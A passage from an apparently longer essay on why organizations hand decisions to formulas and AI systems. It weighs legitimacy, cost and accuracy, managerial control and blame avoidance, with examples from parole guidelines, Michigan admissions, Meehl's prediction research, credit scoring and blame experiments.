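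The numbers protected the Board in individual cases. One federal court wrote that a prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation" than the notice he had received. Hoffman, who quotes this, was the Board's research director and helped to develop the score, so he had reason to pick a favorable ruling. The court was also praising the explanation rather than the decision. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) draws on Porter and others to argue that when outsiders insist on objectivity, they often get a system whose formal compliance is easier to check than the quality of its decisions. A judge could easily confirm that a notice stated the severity, the score and the range. It was harder to judge whether 18 months was the right time for a forger to serve, and the notice didn't address that.

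Congress wrote the main features of the reform into law in 1976, including explicit guidelines and written reasons for refusals. In 1984 it created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges and ended parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 on. The Parole Commission, as the Board was by then called, says that the decision to have sentencing guidelines rested in large part on the success of its own guidelines. The Board lost authority over new federal cases about 15 years after it gave up some discretion, whereas in Porter's account experts give up some discretion to keep their authority.

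Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, suggest why such a bargain might not last. They argue that American agencies owe their legitimacy to public faith in their expertise, and that automation has put that legitimacy in doubt. If a table can set most release dates, legislators may reasonably ask why they need a board of experts. Congress may not have reasoned this way in 1984, but any agency that defends itself by showing how little discretion it uses runs this risk.

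### Michigan gives up its points

*Dequantifying diversity* (Hirschman, Berrey and Rose-Greenland, 2016) traces undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan from 1964 to 2004. At first the university judged most applicants by grades and test scores, but used letters and signs of promise to judge a separate group of disadvantaged applicants, most of them black. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's racial quota in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke*, but allowed race as a "plus factor". Michigan's administrators concluded that they should apply grades and test scores to everyone.

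In 1980 the university adopted a grid, under which it admitted Michigan residents with a grade average of 3.5 and an SAT score of 1000, or 3.0 and 850 if they belonged to an underrepresented minority. Over the next five years applications rose by 40%, and critics complained that the admissions staff were too slow, which gave the university another reason to favor a quick rule.

Outsiders learned to argue in the same terms. When the university turned away many Michigan residents in 1987, newspapers ran stories about rejected students with high grades, including one with an average of 3.88. Families quoted their children's numbers in letters of complaint. In 1995 Carl Cohen, a philosophy professor at the university and a longtime opponent of affirmative action, obtained the grids through a freedom-of-information request. He found ten cells in which the university accepted minority applicants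 and rejected other applicants with the same numbers. The Center for Individual Rights, a conservative legal group, was looking for a university to sue, and one of its directors later said the grids were the main reason it chose Michigan.

By the time the group sued in 1997, the university was replacing the grids with a 150-point index, which a statistician had designed to reproduce the grids' decisions. An applicant needed 100 points. A perfect grade average earned 80, belonging to an underrepresented minority earned 20, top test scores earned 12 and an outstanding essay earned one.

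In June 2003 the Supreme Court ruled against the undergraduate system in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, six to three. The same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the admissions policy of Michigan's law school, five to four. The law school also considered race, but it relied more on expert judgment of each applicant. The Court objected that the undergraduate system's automatic 20 points made race decisive for nearly every minimally qualified minority applicant. It wanted a "highly individualized, holistic review of each applicant's file". The university argued that it had too many applicants for that, but the Court said administrative difficulty was no excuse.

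The university then had two or three people read every application. Its admissions office grew from about 80 employees to 133, and the application form became six pages longer. But grades and test scores kept their importance, and the training materials suggested a range of SAT scores for an "outstanding" applicant. Hirschman and colleagues point out that *Gratz* didn't require the university to scrap the index. The university could have kept points for everything except race and had readers assess each applicant's contribution to diversity.

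The change also made the system harder to check. Anyone could see what the 20 points did, but outsiders couldn't tell how much race counted in a reader's overall rating. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in *Gratz*, preferred an open policy to one that reached similar results through "winks, nods, and disguises". (In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, whose reviewers read whole files, so careful reading no longer protects such a policy.)

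### Uniform treatment or individual consideration?

Hirschman and colleagues say that Michigan "fits poorly" with Porter's account, because the numbers should have protected the university but instead made it a target. They give three reasons: outsiders could easily understand the index, it used a contested category, and the university had a workable alternative. But the case fits Porter better if we consider what the outsiders were demanding.

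A fixed rule is a good answer to critics who ask why two similar people got different results, but a bad answer to those who ask whether anyone considered a particular person's circumstances, because the rule's weights were set before anyone opened that person's file. Institutions should therefore be more likely to turn to numbers when critics demand uniformity, and to judgment when critics demand individual consideration.

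The parole critics mainly wanted uniformity, although ACUS also asked for individual explanations. The Board adopted a table, written reasons and a right to depart from the table, which is roughly what you would expect from this mixture of demands. At Michigan, administrators read *Bakke* as requiring common criteria and adopted a grid. When the Court insisted on individual review in 2003, they went back to reading files.

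Institutions seem to respond to the demands of whoever can enforce them. The students who sued in *Gratz* objected to a "two-track" system, which is a complaint about unequal treatment. They won, and the university responded with more individual judgment, because the Court allowed it to consider race only in that way. Hirschman and colleagues mention that many Native American tribes decide membership by a fixed fraction of ancestry. These rules are as open and as disputed as Michigan's points, but tribes are sovereign in such matters, so nobody outside can enforce a change, and challenges to the rules have mostly failed.

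In the 1970s, some American lenders' credit-scoring systems gave extra points to white borrowers. Congress banned the use of race, and lenders removed it from the scores. Regulators who worried about discrimination later came to see automated lending without race as fairer than a loan officer's overall impression. The scandal resembled Michigan's, but the demand was for uniform treatment, and lenders kept using scores.

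Another possible reason parole kept its numbers and Michigan didn't is that a parole decision has to end in a number of months, whereas an admissions decision is a yes or a no. Hirschman and colleagues expect numbers to be harder to remove from decisions about "how much". Comparing parole with Michigan can't show whether this or scrutiny explains the difference, because the two cases differ in both respects. The credit case slightly favors the scrutiny explanation, because lenders kept their scores even for yes-or-no decisions.

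A researcher could easily misuse this distinction after the fact by claiming that any institution that adopted a formula must have faced demands for uniformity. *Bakke* shows the danger, since Michigan read it as a reason to use a grid and the Court later relied on it to reject one. A real test would require classifying the statute, complaint or ruling before seeing how the institution responded.

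### Fifty years of audits

In *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) study how federal agencies defend their authority in routine work. They use more than 50 years of reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the agencies for Congress. They treat algorithms as part of the longer history of quantification in government, and conclude that this history has changed how people across the government understand legitimacy.

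If they are right, the weak standing that Porter describes as a cause of quantification may also be partly an effect of it. Agencies with weak standing adopt numbers to satisfy their critics, auditors get used to seeing numbers, and eventually a well-regarded agency that relies on judgment looks careless. Weak standing would then predict which agencies quantified early much better than which did so later. Audit reports can support only part of this account, because they are probably better evidence of what auditors came to expect than of why an agency bought a particular system.

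### Chosen cases and circular labels

Historians may have picked the cases that suit the theory, and the exceptions have a selection problem too. Hirschman and colleagues chose Michigan because its outcome was rare, so it shows that institutions can abandon numbers but not how often they do. Comparing Michigan's college with its law school helps, because both faced the same Court and the same opponents at the same time. But this comparison shows which system survived a challenge, whereas Porter asks why institutions adopt such systems.

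State parole boards would make a better sample because there are many of them and they do similar work. A researcher could rate each board's standing in 1970 and then see which boards adopted guidelines. Copying between boards would complicate the results. California's parole board started a somewhat similar system in March 1975, and a federally funded project was already studying guidelines for other states.

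The word "weak" is also a problem, because the federal Board was strong by several measures. The president appointed its members and the Senate confirmed them. Congress had given them broad discretion, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that courts might have no power to review their individual decisions. The Board looks weak only because people criticized it so much, which shows how closely it was scrutinized. Calling it weak because it adopted a table would be circular, as it was with the accountants.

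Defenders of Porter can reply that formal powers are not the same as public acceptance, and that critics were complaining about the Board long before the table existed. This reply avoids the circular reasoning, but the evidence then shows only that an agency under pressure turned to explicit rules, not that an agency with better standing would have resisted them. The Army Corps of Engineers case has the same gap. A survey of how judges, legislators or the public regarded the Board in the late 1960s could help fill it.

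### Trusted bodies that use numbers anyway

Respected institutions also produce plenty of numbers, but this doesn't contradict Porter's argument, which concerns experts who give up discretion. In January 2026 GAO announced that its work had brought $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2025, and its *AI Strategy* (2026) sets out how it will expand its own use of AI. Neither publishing that figure nor using AI as a tool binds GAO to a decision. It uses the figure to advertise its value, not to settle the outcome of an audit, much as the French engineers calculated the benefits of canals without using a formula to choose the route.

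Michigan in the 1980s is a stronger counterexample to the weak-legitimacy explanation. Its reputation was improving, it ranked about 25th in the country, and several senior administrators preferred to judge applicants as individuals, but it still tied its decisions to a grid. Part of the reason was legal caution after *Bakke*, and part was a 40% rise in applications over five years.

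## Do organizations delegate because machines decide better or more cheaply?

The most serious alternative to Porter's explanation is that organizations delegate decisions for practical reasons. A formula may predict better than an expert, and once it exists, running it on another thousand cases costs very little. An organization that wants good decisions at a low price would then use the formula even if everyone trusted its experts. Michigan's 40% rise in applications, for example, made a quick rule attractive regardless of what anyone thought of its admissions staff.

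### Meehl's comparison

The evidence on accuracy is old and unusually consistent. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information already collected about a person. A psychologist predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend might have test scores, a criminal record and interview notes. In clinical prediction she weighs these in her head, while in statistical (or mechanical) prediction a formula combines them the same way every time.

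The formula can be crude. An employer might rate applicants from 1 to 5 on a skills test, a work sample and an interview, add up the ratings, and hire the people with the highest totals. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) explains how to set up such procedures. A person can still conduct and rate the interview. Only the last step, turning the ratings into a decision, has to be mechanical.

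Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared experts with formulas, and in all but one of them the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl reviewed a much larger set of studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the formula "almost invariably" equal or superior. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which covered 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to ties. (Meehl put the experts' share lower, at no more than 5%, in a preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.) Experienced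 judges did no better against the formulas than beginners.

A 10% advantage is modest, and in many of the studies the difference was too small to notice. But if the formula is cheaper, an organization still has a reason to use it when it only does as well as people.

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the equation. But experts may mistake a hunch for evidence as strong as a broken leg.

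### Experts who kept their judgment

Formulas did not spread through psychology within a generation, as they should have if accuracy were enough. In a 1987 survey by Ryan and Sackett, only 2.5% of 163 industrial and organizational psychologists used a formula to combine information when assessing individuals for jobs, despite their professional training in measurement. The *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) received replies from 183 of 491 clinical psychologists. Of those who replied, 98% used their own judgment to make predictions, and 31% used formulas at least sometimes. The most common reason for not using formulas was that the approach is "conceptually misguided".

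Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, ran two surveys of people who make hiring decisions. In the first, 87% of 93 mainly German respondents mostly relied on judgment, usually in a team discussion. In the second, 82% of 230 mainly American respondents mostly relied on judgment. About half of the first group came from a network devoted to evidence-based hiring, so they should have been more open to formulas than most. Eichenauer (2024), in *The Gargantuan Gap*, likewise describes hiring managers' judgment as the usual way to combine results.

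The exact percentages are only moderately reliable. After reading an explanation of the two methods, only 7% of the second group correctly classified all three examples. A larger survey of 1,197 human-resources professionals found that 43% combined test scores and interview ratings in a "standardized" way, but it's unclear what they took that to mean. Even so, judgment was still very common more than 50 years after Meehl's book.

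In the first survey, 35% of those who didn't always use a formula said they couldn't or didn't want to turn all their information into numbers, 30% had no formula available, and 24% said supervisors, colleagues or others wouldn't accept one. Only 14% said they hadn't known that formulas predict better. In the second survey, 23% thought a formula would lower their status, and the same share thought it would reduce their autonomy. Grove and Meehl had suspected such motives, including fear of losing work to a machine. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025) found in *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie* that people use algorithms more when they keep some control over the result.

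Porter would expect experts to resist rules when nobody outside is forcing rules on them, and most of these psychologists and recruiters faced no parliamentary committee or rival agency. But the 24% are harder for his account to explain, because the people around those experts preferred judgment. Outside opinion can therefore discourage the use of a formula as well as encourage it.

Accuracy alone did not get formulas adopted, and there is little reason to expect it to do so for AI diagnosis. But the reasons may still have been practical. A psychologist who predicts that a patient will recover often never finds out what happened, so she can't notice that a formula would have done better. Formulas may also have cost too much. One participant in a focus group run by Neumann and colleagues pointed out that an organization may fill a particular position only once or twice a year, and it would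 have to design a formula for that position and check that it worked. For so few decisions, the formula probably wouldn't be worth the expense.

### When managers overrule the test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that made many hiring decisions and had a clear measure of success. The firms hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. Half of the workers left within 99 days, although the firms had paid for weeks of training. A testing company sold the firms an online questionnaire that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and advertised it as a way to reduce turnover. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

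The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it. Their data covered almost 266,000 hires. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The economists then looked at 445 managers who had the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some made many more than others. The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, compared with other managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions mostly because they noticed something important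 that the ratings missed, those who made more of them should have found better workers.

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. Among them, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, too small to be sure of. In the six firms that supplied figures on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't seem to get faster workers either.

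The study was observational, and its main weakness is that the economists couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would seem to have ignored the test. The results held when the economists kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. The jobs were simple and solitary, and the managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired. A manager's judgment may matter more when hiring a surgeon or a head of department.

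These firms adopted a predictive tool for ordinary business reasons, with no sign that outsiders demanded it. This supports the practical explanation. But all of them left the final decision to managers, who were not required to follow the tool's ratings even though the ratings were better than the managers' exceptions.

### When does delegation pay?

Accuracy and cost both enter a simple calculation. Suppose an office handles *N* cases a year. A caseworker spends *m* minutes on each and costs *w* dollars an hour, including overhead. An AI system costs *F* dollars a year to maintain, test and insure, whatever the caseload, plus *c* dollars for each case. The caseworker gets a fraction *p* of cases wrong, the system gets a fraction *a* wrong, and each mistake costs the office *L* dollars. Delegation saves money when

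*N* × [*wm*/60 − *c* − (*a* − *p*)*L*] > *F*.

The part in brackets is the saving on one case. Dividing *F* by it gives the break-even caseload.

Suppose a caseworker costs $45 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each case, or $15 a case. Suppose also that the fixed cost of the AI system, *F*, is $600,000 a year, and assume for now that the system makes as many mistakes as the caseworker. If the AI costs $39 a case, delegation loses money at any volume. If it costs $3, the office saves $12 a case and breaks even at 50,000 cases a year.

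AI prices can fall that much in a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The table applies the 13-fold rate to the example.

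| | AI cost per case | Saving per case | Break-even caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $39.00 | None | Never pays |
| After 1 year | $3.00 | $12.00 | 50,000 |
| After 2 years | $0.23 | $14.77 | 40,600 |
| After 3 years | $0.02 | $14.98 | 40,000 |

Nearly all of the change comes in the first year or so. Once the AI is much cheaper than the caseworker, further price cuts hardly matter, because the break-even caseload can't fall below 40,000 ($600,000 divided by $15). The exact speed of the decline also isn't very important for this reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. At the fivefold rate, the break-even caseload would be about 83,000 after one year and 45,000 after two.

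Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. They also find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when that level is new to about fivefold a year two years later. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

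For a small office, the fixed cost matters more than the price per case. If a general-purpose model could do the job with little custom work, and *F* fell to $60,000, the office would break even at about 4,100 cases instead of 40,600. But a cheaper model doesn't by itself reduce the cost of testing, security and legal advice.

Suppose the system makes mistakes in 7% of cases and the caseworker in 5%. If each mistake costs the office $200, the extra mistakes cost $4 a case, and the break-even caseload in the second year rises from 40,600 to about 55,700. At roughly $740 a mistake, delegation no longer saves money, however large the caseload. If the system's error rate is instead 3% and each mistake costs $200, the break-even caseload falls to about 32,000.

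But *L* is only what a mistake costs the office. When a lender gives money to someone who doesn't repay, the lender bears the loss. When a welfare office wrongly refuses a family, the family bears most of the loss, and the office may pay nothing unless the family appeals or a court steps in. In that case the office would save money by delegating to a system that is worse than its staff. An organization that cares only about its own costs has a reason to value accuracy only when it bears the losses from its mistakes.

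Cheap AI also makes human review a larger share of the total cost. If a caseworker spends five minutes checking each output, that adds $3.75. In the second year of the example, that would be 94% of the cost of handling a case, so a manager looking for savings would have almost nothing else to cut.

### Credit scoring

American consumer lending is the clearest historical case of these incentives. In 1941 the economist David Durand compared thousands of good and bad installment loans to find out which facts about borrowers were associated with default. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 that sold scoring systems based on the same idea. They reportedly wrote to the 50 largest lenders in the country and got one reply. Credit managers judged applicants by their character and circumstances, and they weren't looking for a system to replace that judgment.

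The economics of small loans gradually changed this. A $300 balance at 18% interest brings in $54 a year before any losses, which doesn't pay for much of a credit manager's time. Some finance companies and department stores were using scores by the 1960s, and then bank credit cards brought in millions of applications.

Lenders could also see whether the scores worked. Unlike the psychologist with her patient, a lender finds out within months if a borrower stops paying, and knows how much it has lost. It never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid, but lenders could still compare a score with a credit manager's record on the loans both would have made.

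Competition made the comparison hard for lenders to ignore. If one lender in a city gets better at picking out good borrowers and offers them better terms, the people it refuses will apply to the other lenders, whose losses will rise even though they have changed nothing. Those lenders then have to improve their own selection or charge everyone more, and charging more loses them more of their good customers.

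Congress later passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in 1974, to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The act's rules let a lender use age in a score if the system was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and didn't count old age against anyone. The lender had to build the system from data on applicants who had and hadn't proved creditworthy, test it by accepted statistical methods, and recheck it from time to time. Credit managers relying on judgment had less freedom to consider age. Lenders also had to be able to give specific reasons for a refusal, which is easier when each item on a form has earned or lost a known number of points.

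The law didn't require lenders to use scores, but it made scores easier to defend than judgment. This legal pressure is the kind of outside scrutiny Porter describes, so credit scoring can't cleanly separate his explanation from the practical one. The timing helps somewhat, because lenders had been buying scores for more than ten years before the act. Cost and losses could therefore start the change without the act, which probably spread and entrenched a practice that was already growing.

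Mortgages are a useful comparison because they moved later. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy many American home loans, encouraged lenders to use credit scores only in 1995. A few hours of an expert's time is a small expense on a loan of $100,000, and a mortgage can take years to go bad, so the practical explanation predicts the delay. (Mortgage lenders were also facing accusations of racial discrimination in the early 1990s, so scrutiny may have had a part in the timing.)

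### Trading without an audience

In automated trading, software decides what to buy or sell and sends the order itself. By about 2009, firms that trade at very high speed accounted for more than half of the trading in American shares. These firms automated because they compete over fractions of a second, not because a court or legislature required it. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is far too slow. If someone had to approve each order, the price would no longer be available by the time the order was sent.

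A firm trading its own money gets feedback almost at once and has no applicants asking for reasons. It also pays for its own mistakes, at least at first. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm roughly $460 million. In the break-even calculation, *L* was very large, but the firms that delegated had evidently decided that the gain from speed was worth the risk.

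In securities trading, scrutiny mostly came after firms had handed decisions to machines. In 2010 the SEC required firms with direct market access to put limits on orders before sending them, and it later penalized Knight Capital for breaking that rule. The safeguards had to be automatic too, because no person could check the orders in time.

Trading shows that an organization can delegate very quickly when its legitimacy isn't in question. This doesn't refute Porter, who was writing about experts whose judgments other people had to accept.

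### Different early adopters

The practical explanation predicts that delegation will come first where there are many similar cases, results arrive quickly, and wasteful organizations lose out to competitors. The legitimacy explanation predicts that it will come first where outsiders contest the decisions and the people making them lack the standing to resist. A large welfare agency under attack for its errors fits both descriptions, so testing the explanations against each other requires organizations that fit only one.

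| Organization | If cost and accuracy matter most | If weak legitimacy matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Call-center firm hiring thousands of people a year, with few complaints | Early | Late |
| Trusted tax office with millions of routine returns | Early | Late |
| Small licensing board with a few hundred cases a year, facing lawsuits over favoritism | Late | Early |

The timing should also differ. If the main reason is cost, delegation should come soon after prices fall or caseloads jump. If it is legitimacy, delegation should come after a lawsuit, a hostile audit or a scandal, even when the new system costs more than the old one, as the parole guidelines apparently did.

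Organizations that delegate for different reasons should also choose different systems. Suppose a vendor offers a complex model that is right 92% of the time and a one-page points table that is right 89% of the time, at the same price. An organization that mainly wants to reduce losses from wrong decisions should buy the model, but one that has to satisfy a suspicious judge should prefer the table, because the judge can read it.

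## Do managers delegate to control staff and avoid blame?

The director of a small office that nobody sues or criticizes may want an AI system even though it would do little to cut costs or increase the office's legitimacy. She can't watch her caseworkers at their desks, she would rather not answer for every unpopular refusal, and the office in the next county has just bought a system. She can have these motives even if outsiders don't distrust her and the system doesn't make better decisions.

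### A rule the director can check

Economists would call the director's difficulty with her caseworkers a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) gives the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The mechanic can charge for repairs the car doesn't need. The owner can be sure of catching him only by watching the whole job, and then he might as well do it himself. Likewise, a director who rereads every file is doing her caseworkers' jobs.

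Rules make caseworkers' decisions much easier to check. The director only has to check that an award matches the table, not whether the caseworker judged well, and software can record every departure for her. The US Board of Parole had this use of rules in mind when it planned to pass routine decisions to a larger staff of examiners.

The disadvantage is that a rule ignores anything it doesn't ask about. Suppose the right emergency grant for a family is *m* + *s*. Here *m* is the amount that the file supports, and *s* is an adjustment for facts that only the caseworker has seen, such as a broken boiler. Across families, *s* averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. A rule that always pays *m* misses by *s*, so its average squared error is σ². A caseworker with discretion takes *s* into account, but she also leans by an amount *b*, because she is more generous or stricter than the director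 would like. She pays *m* + *s* + *b*, and her squared error is *b*². The director should therefore leave the decision to the caseworker when

*b*² < σ².

Discretion is better when staff know a lot that the rule leaves out and mostly share the director's aims. If σ is $100 and the caseworker leans by $40, discretion is better because 40² (1,600) is less than 100² (10,000). If she leans by $150, the rule is better because 150² (22,500) is more than 10,000.

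AI can change this comparison even if the director trusts her staff as much as before. Suppose a system reads the family's letters and photographs as well as the form, and picks up most of what the caseworker used to notice. If the adjustment it still misses has a standard deviation of $30, the system does better than even the caseworker whose bias is only $40. It still misses facts that never reach the file, such as what the caseworker saw in the family's kitchen.

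The calculation assumes that the system has no bias of its own. Dowding and Taylor treat the algorithm as another agent, whose designers may have favored commercial interests over the user's. The vendor may keep the details secret, the user may lack the training to understand them, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. The director could replace caseworkers she can't monitor and still be unable to check how the software makes decisions.

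Even so, she would have more control over her staff, because she could see whether they followed the software. A director can check compliance with a secret model as easily as with a published table, so an organization that mainly wants control has little reason to publish its rule, unlike one that has to satisfy a judge. Whether the rule is published is therefore one way to tell a wish for control from a wish for legitimacy. An organization that wants control is also likely to log overrides and question the staff who make them.

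The evidence that control drives delegation is patchy. None of the 15 firms in the hiring study made managers follow the test, though a head office that wanted control probably would have. Delegation can also give managers less control than it appears to, since staff can adjust what they type into a system. And removing discretion doesn't always improve accuracy. Dowding and Taylor cite research on suspected skin cancers in which combining human and machine judgments produced the most accurate results, but also research on detecting lies in which letting people overrule the software reduced accuracy.

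If control is the main motive, delegation should come first where many junior staff work far from the people responsible for them, and last among specialists who know things their superiors don't. But large staffs usually have large caseloads too, so a motive to cut costs would produce much the same pattern. An agency that spreads its staff over more offices without taking on more cases would be a better test, because the control motive, unlike the cost motive, predicts that it will adopt stricter rules soon afterward.

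### Paying someone else to take the blame

The McShane Group, a consultancy for companies in trouble, once advertised that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent successor would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes the advertisement and tests whether people who delegate an unpopular decision avoid blame for it.

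Students in Zurich played a game in groups of four. One student, the decider, could split 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or take 9 for himself, give 9 to a partner and leave 1 each for the other two. In some versions he could pass the choice to the partner, who gained just as much from the unfair split. The partner had no special knowledge or skill, which removed the usual reasons for delegating. In some versions, one of the two students outside the partnership could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

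Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated the choice and their partner chose the unfair split, the decider lost 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have expected this, since they delegated 56% of the time when they could be punished and 17% of the time when they couldn't. When punishment was possible, deciders could expect 5.93 points from delegating, compared with 4.80 from choosing the fair split and 4.73 from choosing the unfair one.

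In a version with ten rounds, the receivers kept sparing deciders who delegated, even after gaining experience. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

In another version, which is closer to delegating to a machine, the decider could leave the choice to a computerized die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, the decider lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. Using the die reduced the punishment by about 36%, while delegating to a human partner had reduced it by about 70%. A die has no intentions, and the receivers had nobody else to hold responsible. The evidence so far is mixed on whether people treat AI more like the die or the partner.

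### Does a machine take the blame?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that delegating to an algorithm gave people some protection from blame. Their 149 participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm with the same error rate as the participants. Afterward, the person affected could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units (€4). When the agent was an algorithm, choosers received an average of 8.53 units if their own answers failed and 12.96 if the algorithm failed. When the agent was another person, delegating made no clear difference (7.29 against 8.26).

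This is weak evidence that machines protect people better than human delegates do. The researchers tested the two comparisons separately, and the result for the algorithm was only just significant. The failures were also honest mistakes, whereas the partner in Zurich chose the unfair split deliberately. That may be why human delegates took so much more of the blame there.

Other experiments found that AI advice protected people from punishment no better than human advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) let evaluators pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. Evaluators were more lenient if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and it didn't matter whether a person or an AI had written it. But they considered people who followed AI advice more responsible than those who followed human advice.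 The paper cites earlier research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms.

Working alongside AI may even increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to consider a harmful mistake by a two-member team handling bank loans, without showing which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine being the human themselves. Their answers suggested that they saw the AI as less free to act, and so saw the human as the one who could have done otherwise. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a similar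 result in marketing, where managers who relied directly on AI recommendations attracted more blame than those who relied on a human team that used AI.

The results partly depend on how much the person still had to do. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, the algorithm did the whole task once the participant had chosen it. In the loan stories, the human was still part of the team and might have stopped the mistake. If this explanation is right, full delegation protects people from blame better than shared work does, and a caseworker who signs a system's recommendations has little protection. A director may have much more, because the caseworker signed the mistaken recommendation. But this is a guess, since these experiments didn't include a director, a caseworker and a system together.

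A study of mock juries gives some support to the idea that blame moves to whoever is nearest. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans stories in which generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as lost data, and 36% of them assigned part of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame went to the victim or the user, which is better for the company than taking all of it.

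### Do people delegate to escape blame?

Even if delegating to a machine does protect people from blame, that explains why they delegate only if they expect the protection. Feier and colleagues' participants apparently didn't. About 56% delegated when the option was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could easily be chance, and those who thought they had made more mistakes were the most likely to delegate. In *Ain’t blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), people made risky investments for someone else. They relied on an algorithm equally whether the rewards and penalties were set before or after the outcome was known. Someone who wanted an excuse should have relied on it more when the penalties were set afterward.

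*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found a stronger preference for machines in two studies with more than 5,600 participants. People either chose between paying for a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A for seven, or delegated the choice. In the first study, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to people from 20.7% to 15.9%.

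Nobody could punish the participants, so if they delegated to escape anything, it was their own sense of responsibility. In the first study, though, only 19% of those who delegated to the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, while 44% said it would decide better. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of this confidence in the AI was an excuse for delegating. In the second study, participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real, although they knew no more about the system. The difference was small, and some people may simply have thought harder about a real donation.

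Managers can also feel less responsible without intending to avoid blame. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, asked 1,261 managers to check documents containing planted errors, and told them that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had produced them. The label made no clear difference on average. But among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, the "AI employee" label shifted about 9 percentage points of responsibility away from the manager, mostly to the AI. One interviewed manager said that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The effect is less certain because it appears only in a subgroup.

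### Vague instructions

A manager who wants something improper done has a reason not to ask for it explicitly. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when delegating to a machine lets people avoid asking explicitly.

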